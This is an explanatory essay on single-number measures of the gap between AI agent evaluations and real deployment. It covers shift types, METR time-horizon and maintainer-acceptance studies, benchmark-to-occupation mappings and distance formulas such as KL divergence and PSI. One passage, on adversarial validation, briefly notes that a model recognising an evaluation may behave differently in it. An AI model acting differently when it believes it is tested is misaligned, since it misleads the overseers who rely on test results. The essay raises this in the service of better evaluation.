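# Single-number measures of distribution shift between AI evaluation and deployment

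## What a single score of distribution shift is meant to tell you

Evaluators choose the tasks, the software environment and the rule for what counts as success when they test an AI system, but users then put the system to work under other conditions. Researchers in statistics and machine learning call the difference distribution shift, or dataset shift, a term that *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) traces to Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues. The difference matters because most people who quote a test result want to know how the system will perform in use. A coding agent, for example, is a language model with tools for running commands and editing files over many steps. If it fixes 60% of the bugs in a benchmark, it may fix a larger or smaller share of the bugs in a company's own code. Evaluators who cannot run a second test inside the company often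 use a single number for how far apart the two settings are.

### The terms

The evaluation distribution, P, is the mix of tasks, environments and scoring rules that evaluators use to test a system. The deployment distribution, Q, is the mix of tasks, environments and success standards that the system meets in real use. One example of P is the set of tasks behind *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a tracking page from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents. These tasks are self-contained, come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have results that a program can check. METR points out that most real jobs are different because people draw on earlier conversations and long familiarity with a code base, and no program can score what they produce.

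The deployment distribution, Q, depends on the claim. For a claim about one company's bug reports, Q is that company's bug reports. For a claim about work in general, Q is far wider. For example, *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, to 1,016 occupations. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that the deployment distribution defines the population to which a claim applies. A statement about "real-world performance" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies Q.

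Distribution shift is any difference between P and Q. The usual way to divide it up is to write the joint distribution of an input x and an outcome y as p(x) · p(y|x), the probability of each input multiplied by the probability of each outcome given that input. In agent testing, x can be the kind of task and y can be success or failure.

Covariate shift means that p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same. Suppose evaluators test an agent on equal numbers of quick fixes and long rewrites, but the team that adopts it gives it mostly quick fixes. The mix of jobs has changed, but the agent is still as likely to succeed at each kind.

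Conditional shift means that p(y|x) changes, so the same kind of task has a different chance of success. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (METR, 2026) measured a clear case. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real software issues, and an automated grader marks solutions by running tests. Four maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes and decided whether they would accept them. They also re-reviewed human-written changes that the projects had already accepted and approved only 68% of those, so METR scaled the results to allow for that strictness. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still on average about 24 percentage points below the automated pass rate. Only the standard of success differed, since the tasks and code were the same. METR does not interpret the result as a limit on what the agents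 can do, because each agent had one attempt and no feedback.

For label shift, y instead means the correct answer to a question. Label shift occurs when p(y) changes while p(x|y) stays the same. Suppose an agent sorts bug reports into real defects and false alarms. Half of the test reports describe real defects, but only one in ten does in use, although real defects look the same as they did in the test. If the agent is better at spotting defects than at dismissing false alarms, it will score lower in use than in the test.

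Other authors use these terms differently. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) lists prior probability shift, target shift and global drift as other names for label shift. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) treats concept shift and conditional shift as the same thing. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses "concept shift" only for cases where p(x) also does not change.

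Agents tend to face several kinds of change at once. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) separates changes in what users ask, in the available tools, in what the tools return, and in the whole domain. It also points out that such changes cascade, since a misread request affects the steps that follow. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) distinguish five places where an agent's interaction with its environment can change, including the starting state, the observations and the reward. The ranking of the learning methods they compared depended on which part changed, and no method was best for every change. They conclude that a claim of robustness should name the changes it covers.

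The support of a distribution is the range of tasks that occur in it. There are no test results for tasks outside the support of P. METR (2026), in a March note on its modelling assumptions, says its suite has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, so a month-long project lies outside the support. Whole fields of work can be missing too. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) matched 452 public benchmarks to the 41 general work activities in O\*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations, and found no benchmark for 17 of them, all physical or managerial.

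A shift score is a single number that summarises how far Q differs from P. The performance gap is average success under Q minus average success under P, so it is negative when the system does worse in use. In METR's study of maintainers, it was about −24 points. Some papers drop the sign. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a discrepancy between evaluation and deployment as the largest absolute difference in expected reward between the two task distributions for any agent in a given class. This worst-case value is useful for a guarantee, but it doesn't show whether deployment is harder or easier than the test.

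### A running example

An invented example illustrates the difference between a score and a gap. An evaluation contains four equally common types of task. "Tidy" tasks have clear instructions and a clear check for success. "Messy" tasks have missing information or goals that are hard to define. Deployment A is a workplace that uses the same agent on a different mix of tasks.

| Task type | Success rate | Share in evaluation (P) | Share in deployment A (Q) |
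|---|---|---|---|
| Short, tidy | 90% | 25% | 45% |
| Short, messy | 60% | 25% | 25% |
| Long, tidy | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Long, messy | 10% | 25% | 5% |

Average success in the evaluation is (90 + 60 + 50 + 10) / 4 = 52.5%. In deployment A it is 0.45 × 90 + 0.25 × 60 + 0.25 × 50 + 0.05 × 10 = 68.5%. The performance gap is +16 points.

The success rate on each type stays the same, so this is pure covariate shift. The gap is the sum of (qᵢ − pᵢ) · sᵢ over all types, where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of type i and sᵢ is its success rate. The two middle types drop out because their shares do not change, which leaves 0.20 × 90 − 0.20 × 10 = 16. We need the success rates as well as the shares to tell that the change in mix helps.

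### Three questions behind one number

People who ask for a shift score may want to answer any of three questions, each of which needs different evidence: how different deployment is from evaluation, how much performance will change, or whether progress over time on the evaluation will carry over to deployment.

The difference in conditions depends only on P and Q, so for deployment A you can calculate it from the two columns of shares without running the agent. The result gives the size of the difference but not its direction. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which studies pretrained models for tabular data, calls total variation, a standard distance between distributions, "unsigned". It adds that an alarm for falling performance should go off only when a shift hurts accuracy.

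An evaluator also needs success rates that hold under Q to predict the change in performance, because a large shift can be harmless. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) tested a tumour-classifying model at two new sites. The input images had shifted a great deal at both, but the model became substantially worse at only one. *Severe but Harmless* (2026) tested forecasting models, without retraining, under nine combinations of dataset and shift. The models held steady or improved in seven. They improved under the most severe shifts, which were to off-peak periods. The largest loss of forecasting skill came at weekends in one dataset, where the measured severity was the lowest for that dataset.

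Performance sometimes falls as the measured distance between training and test data grows. In *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning* (2025), an agent that controlled traffic let fewer vehicles through as test traffic patterns grew more distant from training patterns, so long as the total number of vehicles stayed fixed. When the pattern stayed fixed and the total changed, the agent did worse whether the total rose or fell, and a distance between patterns doesn't measure that change. A score may predict performance well in the setting where someone has checked it, but that check doesn't establish that it will do so in other settings.

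The figure of 68.5% for deployment A also assumes that the evaluation's success rates stay the same in deployment, because it was calculated by reweighting those rates by the new shares. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tried this kind of reweighting on a model that predicts which customers will leave a service. The estimates were accurate when the customer population changed, but much worse when a data fault altered the activity shown to the model while the customers behaved as before. It is impossible to tell from the observed inputs alone which of the two has happened.

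The gap between evaluation and deployment performance at one date does not determine how fast each improves. Suppose a new model raises success on long, messy tasks in the running example from 10% to 30% and changes nothing else. The evaluation average rises by 5 points, but the average in deployment A rises by only 1 point, because such tasks are rare there. A gain of 10 points on short, tidy tasks would instead raise the evaluation average by 2.5 points and the deployment average by 4.5.

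Much of the argument about progress in AI agents relies on the time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure at METR in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, timed skilled people on most of them, ran each model about eight times per task, and fitted the curve p(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t)). Here t is the human time for a task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. Horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter. METR (2026) stressed in a January note on the measure's limitations that it describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long an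 AI can work alone. The same note puts the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR warns on its tracking page that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the suite it used. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks.

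It is still disputed whether a trend in horizons on P also holds on Q. Kwa and colleagues found that, among tasks of equal length, models did worse on messier ones but improved at a similar pace on messier and tidier ones. METR's study of maintainers gives weak evidence of a difference in pace. Acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automated pass rate, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only models that were state of the art at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a slower trend. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* goes much further, arguing that horizons on OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. This is a commentator's reading of a few months of one company's data, but the data do come from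 Q.

### Three families of score

Distances computed from data compare a sample from each setting, using the same features for both (such as task length or topic), and give a number that is zero when the two samples match. They suit operators who monitor a running system, because inputs arrive all day while graded outcomes are slow and expensive to get. Operators use the distance to decide whether to raise an alarm, hand over to a person or test again. For safety-critical machines, Hodge and colleagues tie that decision to the operational design domain, the range of conditions for which the developers have argued that the system is safe. Logs kept for monitoring are not necessarily suitable for other purposes. For example, California's reports of disengagements in self-driving tests, one of the cases Lin and colleagues examine, record each company's activity, but the disengagement rates can't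 be used to rank the companies because they choose different routes and vehicles.

A checklist total is the number of features on a list that a person finds in a task. METR's messiness score, which uses a list of 16 features of untidy real work, is one example. A checklist needs no sample of deployment data, which makes it attractive to forecasters because the deployments they care about may not exist yet. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* proposes a common scale of task complexity to help people who choose or design benchmarks see which parts of real work a benchmark covers. A buyer choosing between two agents may care less about the gap between test and deployment than about whether the agent that did better in the test will also do better in use. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) makes that the central question for deployment and cites an analysis by Bandel and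 colleagues in which rank correlations between six agent benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85.

One way to measure shift is to test how easily a classifier can tell the two settings apart. An analyst mixes equal numbers of examples from each setting and trains the classifier to identify where each one came from. Accuracy near 50% means the classifier found no usable difference, and accuracy near 100% means the settings are easy to separate. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* applies this method, called adversarial validation, to loans, where rising wages or a new lending policy can make past applicants a poor guide to present ones. A modelling team can use the result to decide which old records still resemble today's cases. Evaluators of language models have another reason to run such a test, using the model itself as the classifier, because a model that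 recognises an evaluation may behave differently in it. For the other uses, the weakness is that any consistent difference can raise the score. If every evaluation task arrives in one file format and every real task in another, the classifier will be right every time, even if the format has no effect on the agent's success.

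## Describing the evaluation and deployment conditions to be compared

Evaluators compute a shift score from a record of the evaluation and deployment settings, so a difference that nobody recorded can't affect the result. To make the record, they decide what counts as one case, where to get information about deployment, how much weight to give each case and which features to record. The score summarizes the feature profile, which is the full list of ways in which a task or setting differs from some reference, such as a typical test task.

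### What counts as one case

The unit can be a prompt, a task, a session or a whole job. Prompts are the easiest to collect because chat services store them one by one. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of real requests to scientific agents, points out that earlier benchmarks built from chat logs, such as WildBench, grade a single reply rather than an agent's work. For agents, a prompt is often too small a unit, because a message such as "now do the same for the other file" can't be understood without the messages before it. If graders keep having to read neighbouring messages, a larger unit is needed.

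A task is a piece of work with a result that someone can accept or reject. Most agent benchmarks use this unit, which makes P and Q easier to compare. However, work may be divided differently in P and Q, so that one company's ticket contains what would count as five tasks in a benchmark. If an apparent difference in task length disappears when one person divides both sets into tasks, the difference came from how the work was divided.

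A session includes everything that passes between a user and an agent in one sitting, including questions and corrections. This unit suits agents that people steer during the work. But users sometimes make several unrelated requests in one session, and graders then disagree about whether it succeeded. Using an occupation as the unit links the comparison to statistics on employment and pay, but nobody can grade an agent on a whole occupation, such as accounting, and every task in the occupation gets the same description.

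The measured mix of long and short tasks depends on whether the evaluator counts tasks or prompts. In deployment A of the running example, 30% of tasks are long. If users send ten prompts for each long task and two for each short one, 68% of prompts belong to long tasks. An evaluator who counts tasks in the test and prompts in deployment would report a large shift even if the work were identical in both.

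### Where the deployment data come from

Usage logs show what people ask for. *RealClawBench* (2026) builds a benchmark from real sessions between programmers and agents, and uses the same logs to measure how far other benchmarks are from real use. It compares the mix of task categories and counts signs that a request depends on local files, explicit constraints or the current state of the machine. A benchmark built from logs will resemble them, so the paper repeats the comparison with a later batch that supplied no tasks. Its benchmark is still the closest, though the paper claims only that it matches one population of users.

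Logs become less realistic when evaluators keep only the tasks they can score automatically. According to *K-Bench*, a task could enter RealClawBench's set of 281 only if a program could verify the result. K-Bench keeps the requests as they came, which preserves their mix, but its scores depend on judges. Other filters can also make the cases less realistic. Terzolo, Yi and colleagues, in *Towards Real-World Evaluation of Agentic Work in Freelance Marketplaces*, started with real freelance jobs and kept fixed-price ones with a single milestone that an automated check judged feasible. This probably excludes jobs that grow or change halfway. Comparing the features of the cases before and after a filter shows how much it has changed the mix.

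A company that hasn't yet adopted an agent has no logs, and users of an existing agent may give it only work they already trust it to do. Occupational databases such as O\*NET cover work that nobody has handed to an agent, but they describe it only in short standard phrases. Experts can also list tasks. Stanford SALT Lab's *Future of Work with AI Agents* describes JobBench, a benchmark based on work professionals want to delegate to AI. Such a list shows what people want, but not how often the work comes up. If the first months of logs show a very different mix of tasks, the list was a poor stand-in for Q.

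Evaluators who use logs also need to know how many times an event could have occurred. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with US crash reports for automated vehicles. A company that drives more miles has more opportunities to crash, and several reports may describe the same crash. Lin and colleagues contrast these reports with a study by Kusano and colleagues, who could compare Waymo's vehicles with human drivers because they knew the vehicles had driven 7.14 million miles without a human driver. For a coding agent, the equivalent of mileage is the number of tasks people gave it, including those they abandoned.

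Evaluators also need to know the limits of a deployment. An automated vehicle's operational design domain sets these limits, which may cover geography, road type, weather and traffic. Evaluators need the domain to decide which cases belong in Q, but they also need usage data to find the share of each kind of case, because two cities can lie inside the same domain even if one has far more rain. If the logs contain many cases from outside the domain, either the description of the deployment is wrong or users are ignoring its limits. Lin and colleagues argue that conclusions about conditions outside the domain need additional evidence.

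### Mapping benchmarks to occupations

The largest comparison based on occupational data is *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, published in March 2026 by Zora Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. They selected 43 benchmarks in which an agent acts in an interactive environment and at least some tasks correspond to real work. They made two sets of categories from O\*NET. One divides work by domain, from 23 job families down to occupations and their tasks. The other contains 41 work activities, which they call skills, such as getting information or working with computers. They gave GPT-5 each benchmark instruction with the categories and asked it to pick all that applied. It returned valid domains for 91.2% of examples and valid skills for 95.5%.

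The benchmarks contain 72,342 tasks in total, but Wang and colleagues mapped only 10,288 of them to save money. They sampled the larger benchmarks in batches of five until new batches added little to the range of categories. WorkArena has 16,833 tasks and OfficeBench has 300, but each contributes 300 examples, so the resulting mix is closer to an average over benchmarks than to an average over tasks.

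The paper gives two different accounts of its manual check. In the main text, two annotators reviewed 90 examples and agreed with the model on about 91% of domains and 89% of skills. In the appendix, three graduate students reviewed 20 examples from each benchmark, with agreement of 92% and 93%. In both accounts, up to about one label in ten is disputable. For instance, an instruction to build a music recommendation system could belong to media or to computing.

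Computer and mathematical work dominates the benchmarks but makes up 7.6% of US employment by the authors' figures. They also used a language model to estimate how much of each occupation's work is digital, since agents could most easily help with digital work. Management is 88% digital but accounts for 1.4% of benchmark examples. Legal work is 70% digital and accounts for 0.3%, and architecture and engineering is 71% digital and accounts for 0.7%.

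The mismatch in skills is similar. The benchmarks concentrate on getting information and working with computers, which represent 3.1% and 2.4% of employment. Wang and colleagues calculated these percentages by weighting the number of workers in each occupation by O\*NET's rating of how important the skill is there, so they aren't counts of people who use the skill. Interaction with other people, which matters in most jobs, hardly appears in the benchmarks. Wang and colleagues attribute these patterns to developers favouring work that is easy to specify and check. They acknowledge that software can serve many other fields, so coding ability may help with work that the benchmarks don't test directly.

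The mismatch looks smaller when measured by the proportion of categories with at least one example, which is 56.5% for domains and 85.4% for skills. This coverage roughly measures the support of P, and one task is enough to cover a category. It also depends on the matching rule. The 85.4% corresponds to 35 of the 41 work activities, whereas the financial-services study mentioned earlier found no benchmark for 17 of the same 41. The two studies used different benchmarks, and Wang and colleagues let one example count towards several activities.

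### Changing the weights

The apparent size of the mismatch depends on the weight given to each kind of work. *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, an article about the study, gives the values from its chart for three job families. The table shows these values as shares of the three-family total.

| Job family | Benchmark examples | Workers | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | about 70% | 15% | 20% |
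| Office and administrative support | about 26% | 53% | 32% |
| Management | 2–5% | 32% | 48% |

Office work's share of examples is about half its share of workers, but about four-fifths of its share of pay. Management's share of examples is far below its share of workers, and even further below its share of pay. The benchmark column gives a range for management because the sources conflict. The article gives 676 examples, while the paper's 1.4% implies about 270. If the chart's 5.2 million computing workers are 7.6% of the total, the total is only about 68 million people, so the percentage probably has a narrower base than all US employment.

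If Q is the current use of agents, the benchmarks look much less lopsided. The Decoder's *AI agent benchmarks obsess over coding* cites an analysis by Anthropic in which software development accounts for nearly 50% of agents' tool calls through the company's public interface. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command, and coding tasks may involve more of them than other tasks do. Present use also reflects what agents already do well. Weights based on usage therefore suit a claim about today's users, but a forecaster studying the whole economy has more reason to weight by employment or pay.

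For a single deployment, a manager can weight by frequency to estimate how often the agent will succeed, or by hours to estimate how much of the workload it can take over. Multiplying those hours by wages gives the cost of labour. Weighting by harm makes sense when a few failures could do most of the damage, but the estimate then depends on very few records. Lin and colleagues note that demonstrating a difference in severe crashes would take hundreds of millions of miles.

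Suppose short tasks in the running example take one hour and long ones take eight. Average success is 52.5% in the evaluation and 68.5% in deployment A when each task counts once, and 35% and about 51.5% when tasks are weighted by hours. The performance gap is about +16 points either way. But if an evaluator counts each task once in the evaluation and weights by hours in deployment, the gap becomes −1 point and the improvement seems to vanish, so both sides need the same weights. When a conclusion reverses under another reasonable choice, the evaluator should report both results.

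### What an occupation label leaves out

Two tasks from the same occupation can differ in almost everything except their subject. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, February 2026), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, examines three benchmarks of paid digital work. OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks written by experts from 44 occupations, and the tasks take a professional 7 hours on average. The Remote Labor Index has 240 projects that freelancers completed for real clients, with an average reported time of 29 hours. APEX-Agents has 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law that average 2 hours.

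GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents all give the agent one prompt and grade one set of outputs, although people at work often ask questions and revise after feedback. The tasks also lack business context, such as a company's policies and strategy. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index provide only the information the task requires. APEX-Agents mixes it with irrelevant files, but Brand and Burnham can't say how realistic that mix is. They consider the clean set-up more realistic for freelance projects than for office work, so the same feature of an evaluation can be a large shift from one Q and a small shift from another.

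Dates, tools and time limits can also differ. About 5% of GDPval tasks assume a date that has passed, so an agent with web access may find out what happened in a period it is supposed to predict. In the Remote Labor Index, some agents couldn't use Photoshop because it doesn't run on Linux, and the first evaluations allowed them only one hour per project, a limit the organisers later extended. In February 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had the top score on both APEX-Agents, at 30%, and the Remote Labor Index, at 4%. These scores are out of date and the two benchmarks cover different fields, but the gap shows that tasks labelled "economically valuable work" can vary widely in difficulty.

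An evaluator could reweight GDPval to match a company's occupations exactly. A shift score based only on occupation would then be zero, even if nobody at the company ever receives everything they need in a single message. The evaluator could catch this by pairing twenty test tasks with real tasks that have the same label and listing how each pair differs. A difference that appears in most pairs belongs among the recorded features.

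### Context that the task text does not contain

Even the full text of a task can omit a condition that matters, such as context. Kwa and colleagues define context as information that experienced employees use but that is missing from the task description and unknown to most outside experts. For example, a maintainer who remembers a program's past bugs may immediately guess the cause of a new one.

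In a small study at METR, Kwa and colleagues took five recent issues from an internal code repository and split one in two, making six tasks. On the four tasks with times for both groups, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the repository's maintainers. One task took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. These numbers are rough, because one contractor's solution still needed changes before the maintainers could accept it and another contractor worked on a slightly different version of the issue, but the range is still far too wide for an evaluator to ignore.

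They also tested three models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The models' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. One issue required simple comments in ten files, which took a maintainer under five minutes, but no model completed it in about 30 attempts. The contractors often didn't know the tools, while the models knew the tools but had trouble with the wider code base. These models are too old for their results to show how well current agents cope with missing context, but the difference between contractors and maintainers doesn't depend on the models.

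The choice of whom to time affects any comparison that uses task length. With a cut-off of one hour, all four issues are short by the maintainers' times and long by the contractors'. METR mostly uses outside professionals to time its tasks, so a company that used its own staff's times for Q would record shorter tasks for the same work. Wang and colleagues object to human time for a related reason, that it mixes the difficulty of a task with the ability of the person. They count steps in the agent's workflow instead. To check this measure, they had a language model compare tasks from adjacent levels, and it rated the higher-level task as more complex in 82.6% of comparisons. Counting steps avoids choosing a reference person, but it doesn't record whether the work depends on knowledge from outside the task.

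### A specification for a coding agent

Lin and colleagues recommend starting with the claim and then writing an "evaluation contract" that lists what the evidence must include. The invented specification below does this for deployment A. The claim is that the agent will complete a certain share of one company's software tickets over the next three months.

| Item | Evaluation (P) | Deployment A (Q) |
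|---|---|---|
| Unit | One benchmark task | One ticket, from assignment to acceptance or abandonment |
| Source | All tasks in the benchmark | Random sample of 400 tickets from the past three months |
| Boundary | Python code in an isolated environment | Python code, no access to live systems, human review of every change |
| Weights | Each task counts once; repeat by hours | Each ticket counts once; repeat by hours |
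| Length | Time for an outside engineer | Time for an outside engineer |
| Tidiness | Clear instructions and a clear check, or not | Same rule, same labellers |
| Prior context | None needed | Staff mark tickets that depend on knowledge of the code base |
| Interaction | One prompt, no feedback | Questions and corrections allowed |
| Success | Automated tests pass | A maintainer accepts the change |

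The last row matters because automated tests and maintainers can disagree about the same code, as METR's study of merge decisions found. The choice of judge also matters. In Kwa and colleagues' internal study, scores from different maintainers had correlations of 88–91%, compared with 50–60% for those from contractors.

The company may also want to record the subject of each ticket. *TerminalWorld* (2026) compared 1,530 tasks based on real command-line work with 241 from Terminal-Bench, a popular benchmark that experts wrote by hand. Cloud infrastructure, software container management and automated pipelines for building and releasing code were badly under-represented in Terminal-Bench. If a team that mostly does such work recorded only the length and tidiness of its tickets, its work would look much closer to the benchmark than it is.

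In the sample of 400 tickets, 180 are short and tidy, 100 are short and messy, 100 are long and tidy, and 20 are long and messy. These shares match the running example. The share of long, messy tickets is the least certain relative to its size, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 7%, yet these tickets account for about 13% of the hours. Two people should label some of the tickets independently to see how often they disagree about which are messy. The company should then recompute the shares on the next month's tickets, because if the mix has already changed, it may not hold for the three months the claim covers.

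## Computing a distance between two sets of data

Once an evaluator knows the share of each task type in both settings, computing a distance takes one line of arithmetic. Choosing a formula and working out how much of the result is noise are harder. In the running example, each of the four types makes up 25% of the evaluation, but the shares in deployment A are 45%, 25%, 25% and 5%. Common distance formulas give values between 0.05 and 0.6 for this difference, so a reader needs to know which formula produced a score.

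As before, pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of type i in the evaluation and in deployment. The usual way to estimate a measure that compares categories is to put the observed shares into its formula.

### Measures for categories of task

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in each category's share, ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|. For deployment A it is ½ × (0.20 + 0 + 0 + 0.20) = 0.20. The evaluator would have to replace 20% of the test tasks with tasks of another type to match the deployment. The value is 0 when the two mixes match and 1 when they have no type in common. The main choice in using this measure is the list of categories.

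du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, suggest that banks use the complement of total variation, which they call the overlapping statistic. It adds up the smaller of the two shares for each type, and deployment A scores 0.80. Their reason is practical: bank staff can explain to anyone that 80% of the two mixes coincide.

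If the success rate on each type stays the same, the performance gap can't be larger than the total variation multiplied by the difference between the highest and lowest success rates. For deployment A, this limit is 0.20 × 80 = 16 points. The actual gap is also 16 points because the whole change in mix is from the hardest type to the easiest.

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares ratios of shares instead of differences. The formula is KL(Q‖P) = Σ qᵢ · ln(qᵢ / pᵢ), which for deployment A gives 0.45 × ln 1.8 + 0.05 × ln 0.2 = 0.184 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. This is how strongly one deployment task favours Q over P as its source, on average. Evidence in nats adds across separate tasks, so 25 tasks would typically favour Q by e^(25 × 0.184), or about 100 to 1.

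KL divergence generally changes when P and Q are swapped, so the user has to choose a direction. For the same data, KL(P‖Q) is 0.255 nats. KL(Q‖P) becomes infinite if deployment contains a type that is missing from the evaluation. An infinite score is a fair warning that the evaluation doesn't cover some tasks, but analysts can't plot or average it. They often avoid it by adding a small count to every category, but the result then depends on the count they add.

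Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids infinite values by comparing each setting with the midpoint of the two, M = ½(P + Q). It is the average of KL(P‖M) and KL(Q‖M), which is 0.051 nats for deployment A. *dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026), a software library for finding shifts in health data, uses the square root of this value. The square root is a distance in the mathematical sense, and with base-2 logarithms it runs from 0 to 1. In base 2, the divergence for deployment A is 0.073 and its square root is 0.27. An evaluator could therefore report 0.051, 0.073 or 0.27 for the same comparison and call each "Jensen-Shannon", so evaluators should state the base and whether they took the square root.

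### The population stability index and its cut-offs

Banks use the population stability index (PSI) to check whether current borrowers still resemble those in the data used to build a credit model. The formula is Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) · ln(qᵢ / pᵢ), which equals KL(Q‖P) + KL(P‖Q), so swapping P and Q doesn't change the result. For deployment A, the PSI is 0.184 + 0.255 = 0.44. The growth in short, tidy tasks contributes 0.12 of this and the decline in long, messy tasks contributes 0.32. Both shares changed by 20 points, but the decline contributes more because a fall from 25% to 5% is a much larger change in ratio.

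Many users compare the PSI to two customary cut-offs, 0.1 and 0.25. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces both to Lewis, who named the index in 1994. In an example, Lewis took a value below 0.10 to mean that no action was necessary, a value from 0.10 to 0.25 to call for investigation, and a value above 0.25 to mean that the bank might have to rebuild its model. Lewis didn't link these values to a stated amount of change or to sampling error. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, adds that people apply them without reference to the rates of false alarms and missed shifts. Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)* uses a cut-off of 0.2, not 0.25, for a severe difference.

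If half of the test tasks have some feature, the PSI for that feature reaches 0.1 when about 66% of deployment tasks have it, and 0.25 when about 74% do. A team can decide whether changes of that size matter for its own agent.

Sample size also affects how often the PSI crosses a cut-off by chance. If nothing has changed and the evaluation's shares are known exactly, the average PSI is roughly (number of categories − 1) / n, where n is the number of deployment cases. Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million datasets for each of several conditions. With no shift and 50 cases in ten equally common categories, the PSI was 0.25 or more in 23.6% of datasets. This happened in 2.3% of datasets with 50 cases in five categories, and in 0.9% with 100 cases in ten categories. False alarms became rarer as samples grew in these simulations, although Minitab's documentation suggests that the PSI tends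 to increase with sample size.

Potgieter and colleagues also simulated a real shift with a true PSI of 0.1. With ten categories, the computed PSI exceeded 0.25 in 55% of datasets of 50 cases, but in only 0.03% of datasets of 500 cases. They count the second result as a failure to detect a moderate shift, but the true PSI is below 0.25, so the larger sample gave the more accurate answer. A simulation can't settle whether a shift of that size should trigger a rebuild.

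Their alternative starts with a tolerance, such as a change of 5 percentage points in any category. The tolerance can't exceed the smallest category's share in the reference data. The user then tests whether the data show a change beyond the tolerance, with a critical value that depends on the sample size and the number of categories. The test uses the chi-square divergence, Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)² / pᵢ, which is 0.32 for deployment A. Unlike the customary cut-offs, this approach requires the user to decide how much change is acceptable before seeing the result.

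Empty categories cause a separate problem. Suppose deployment A had no long, messy tasks and 50% short, tidy ones. According to du Pisanie and colleagues, the PSI is then infinite. Potgieter and colleagues use a version of the formula that leaves out any category with no current cases. Their version gives 0.17, which is below the upper cut-off and lower than the earlier score of 0.44, even though the shift is larger. Users of PSI software therefore need to know how it handles empty categories.

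### Measures that use how far apart tasks are

Total variation, KL, Jensen-Shannon and the PSI don't depend on which categories resemble each other. If 20% of tasks change from one hour to two hours, and the evaluator puts those lengths in different categories, the score is the same as if they had changed to two months.

Wasserstein-1 distance is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, where each share moved is multiplied by the distance it moves. For values on a line, it equals the area between the two cumulative curves, ∫ |F_P(x) − F_Q(x)| dx, where F(x) is the share of tasks with values at or below x. For two samples of equal size, the estimate is the average absolute difference between their values after each sample is sorted and the values are paired in order.

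If we place the four task types at 1, 2, 3 and 4, deployment A has a Wasserstein-1 distance of 0.6, because 20% of the tasks move three steps. But these positions are arbitrary. If a change in length counts as one step and a change in tidiness as another, the same tasks move two steps and the distance is 0.4. Du Pisanie and colleagues similarly object to using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative curves, for categories with no natural order, such as whether a customer applied in a branch, online or by phone.

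Wasserstein-1 works best for a quantity with real units. With short tasks at one hour and long ones at eight, as before, the distance in task length between the evaluation and deployment A is 0.20 × 7 = 1.4 hours. Measured in doublings of length, it is 0.20 × 3 = 0.6. Hours are suitable for questions about workload, but doublings are better when an evaluator cares about ratios of length, because a few very long projects would otherwise determine the result.

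Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can compare whole texts as well as single numbers. Evaluators usually convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers from a neural network. Similar texts tend to have embeddings that are close together. Evaluators also choose a kernel, k(x, y), a function that is high for similar items and low for dissimilar ones. The squared MMD is the average of k over pairs of evaluation items, plus the average over pairs of deployment items, minus twice the average over pairs with one item from each. It is zero if items are, on average, as similar across the two settings as within them. An unbiased estimate leaves out each item's comparison with itself and can be slightly negative when there is little or no shift.

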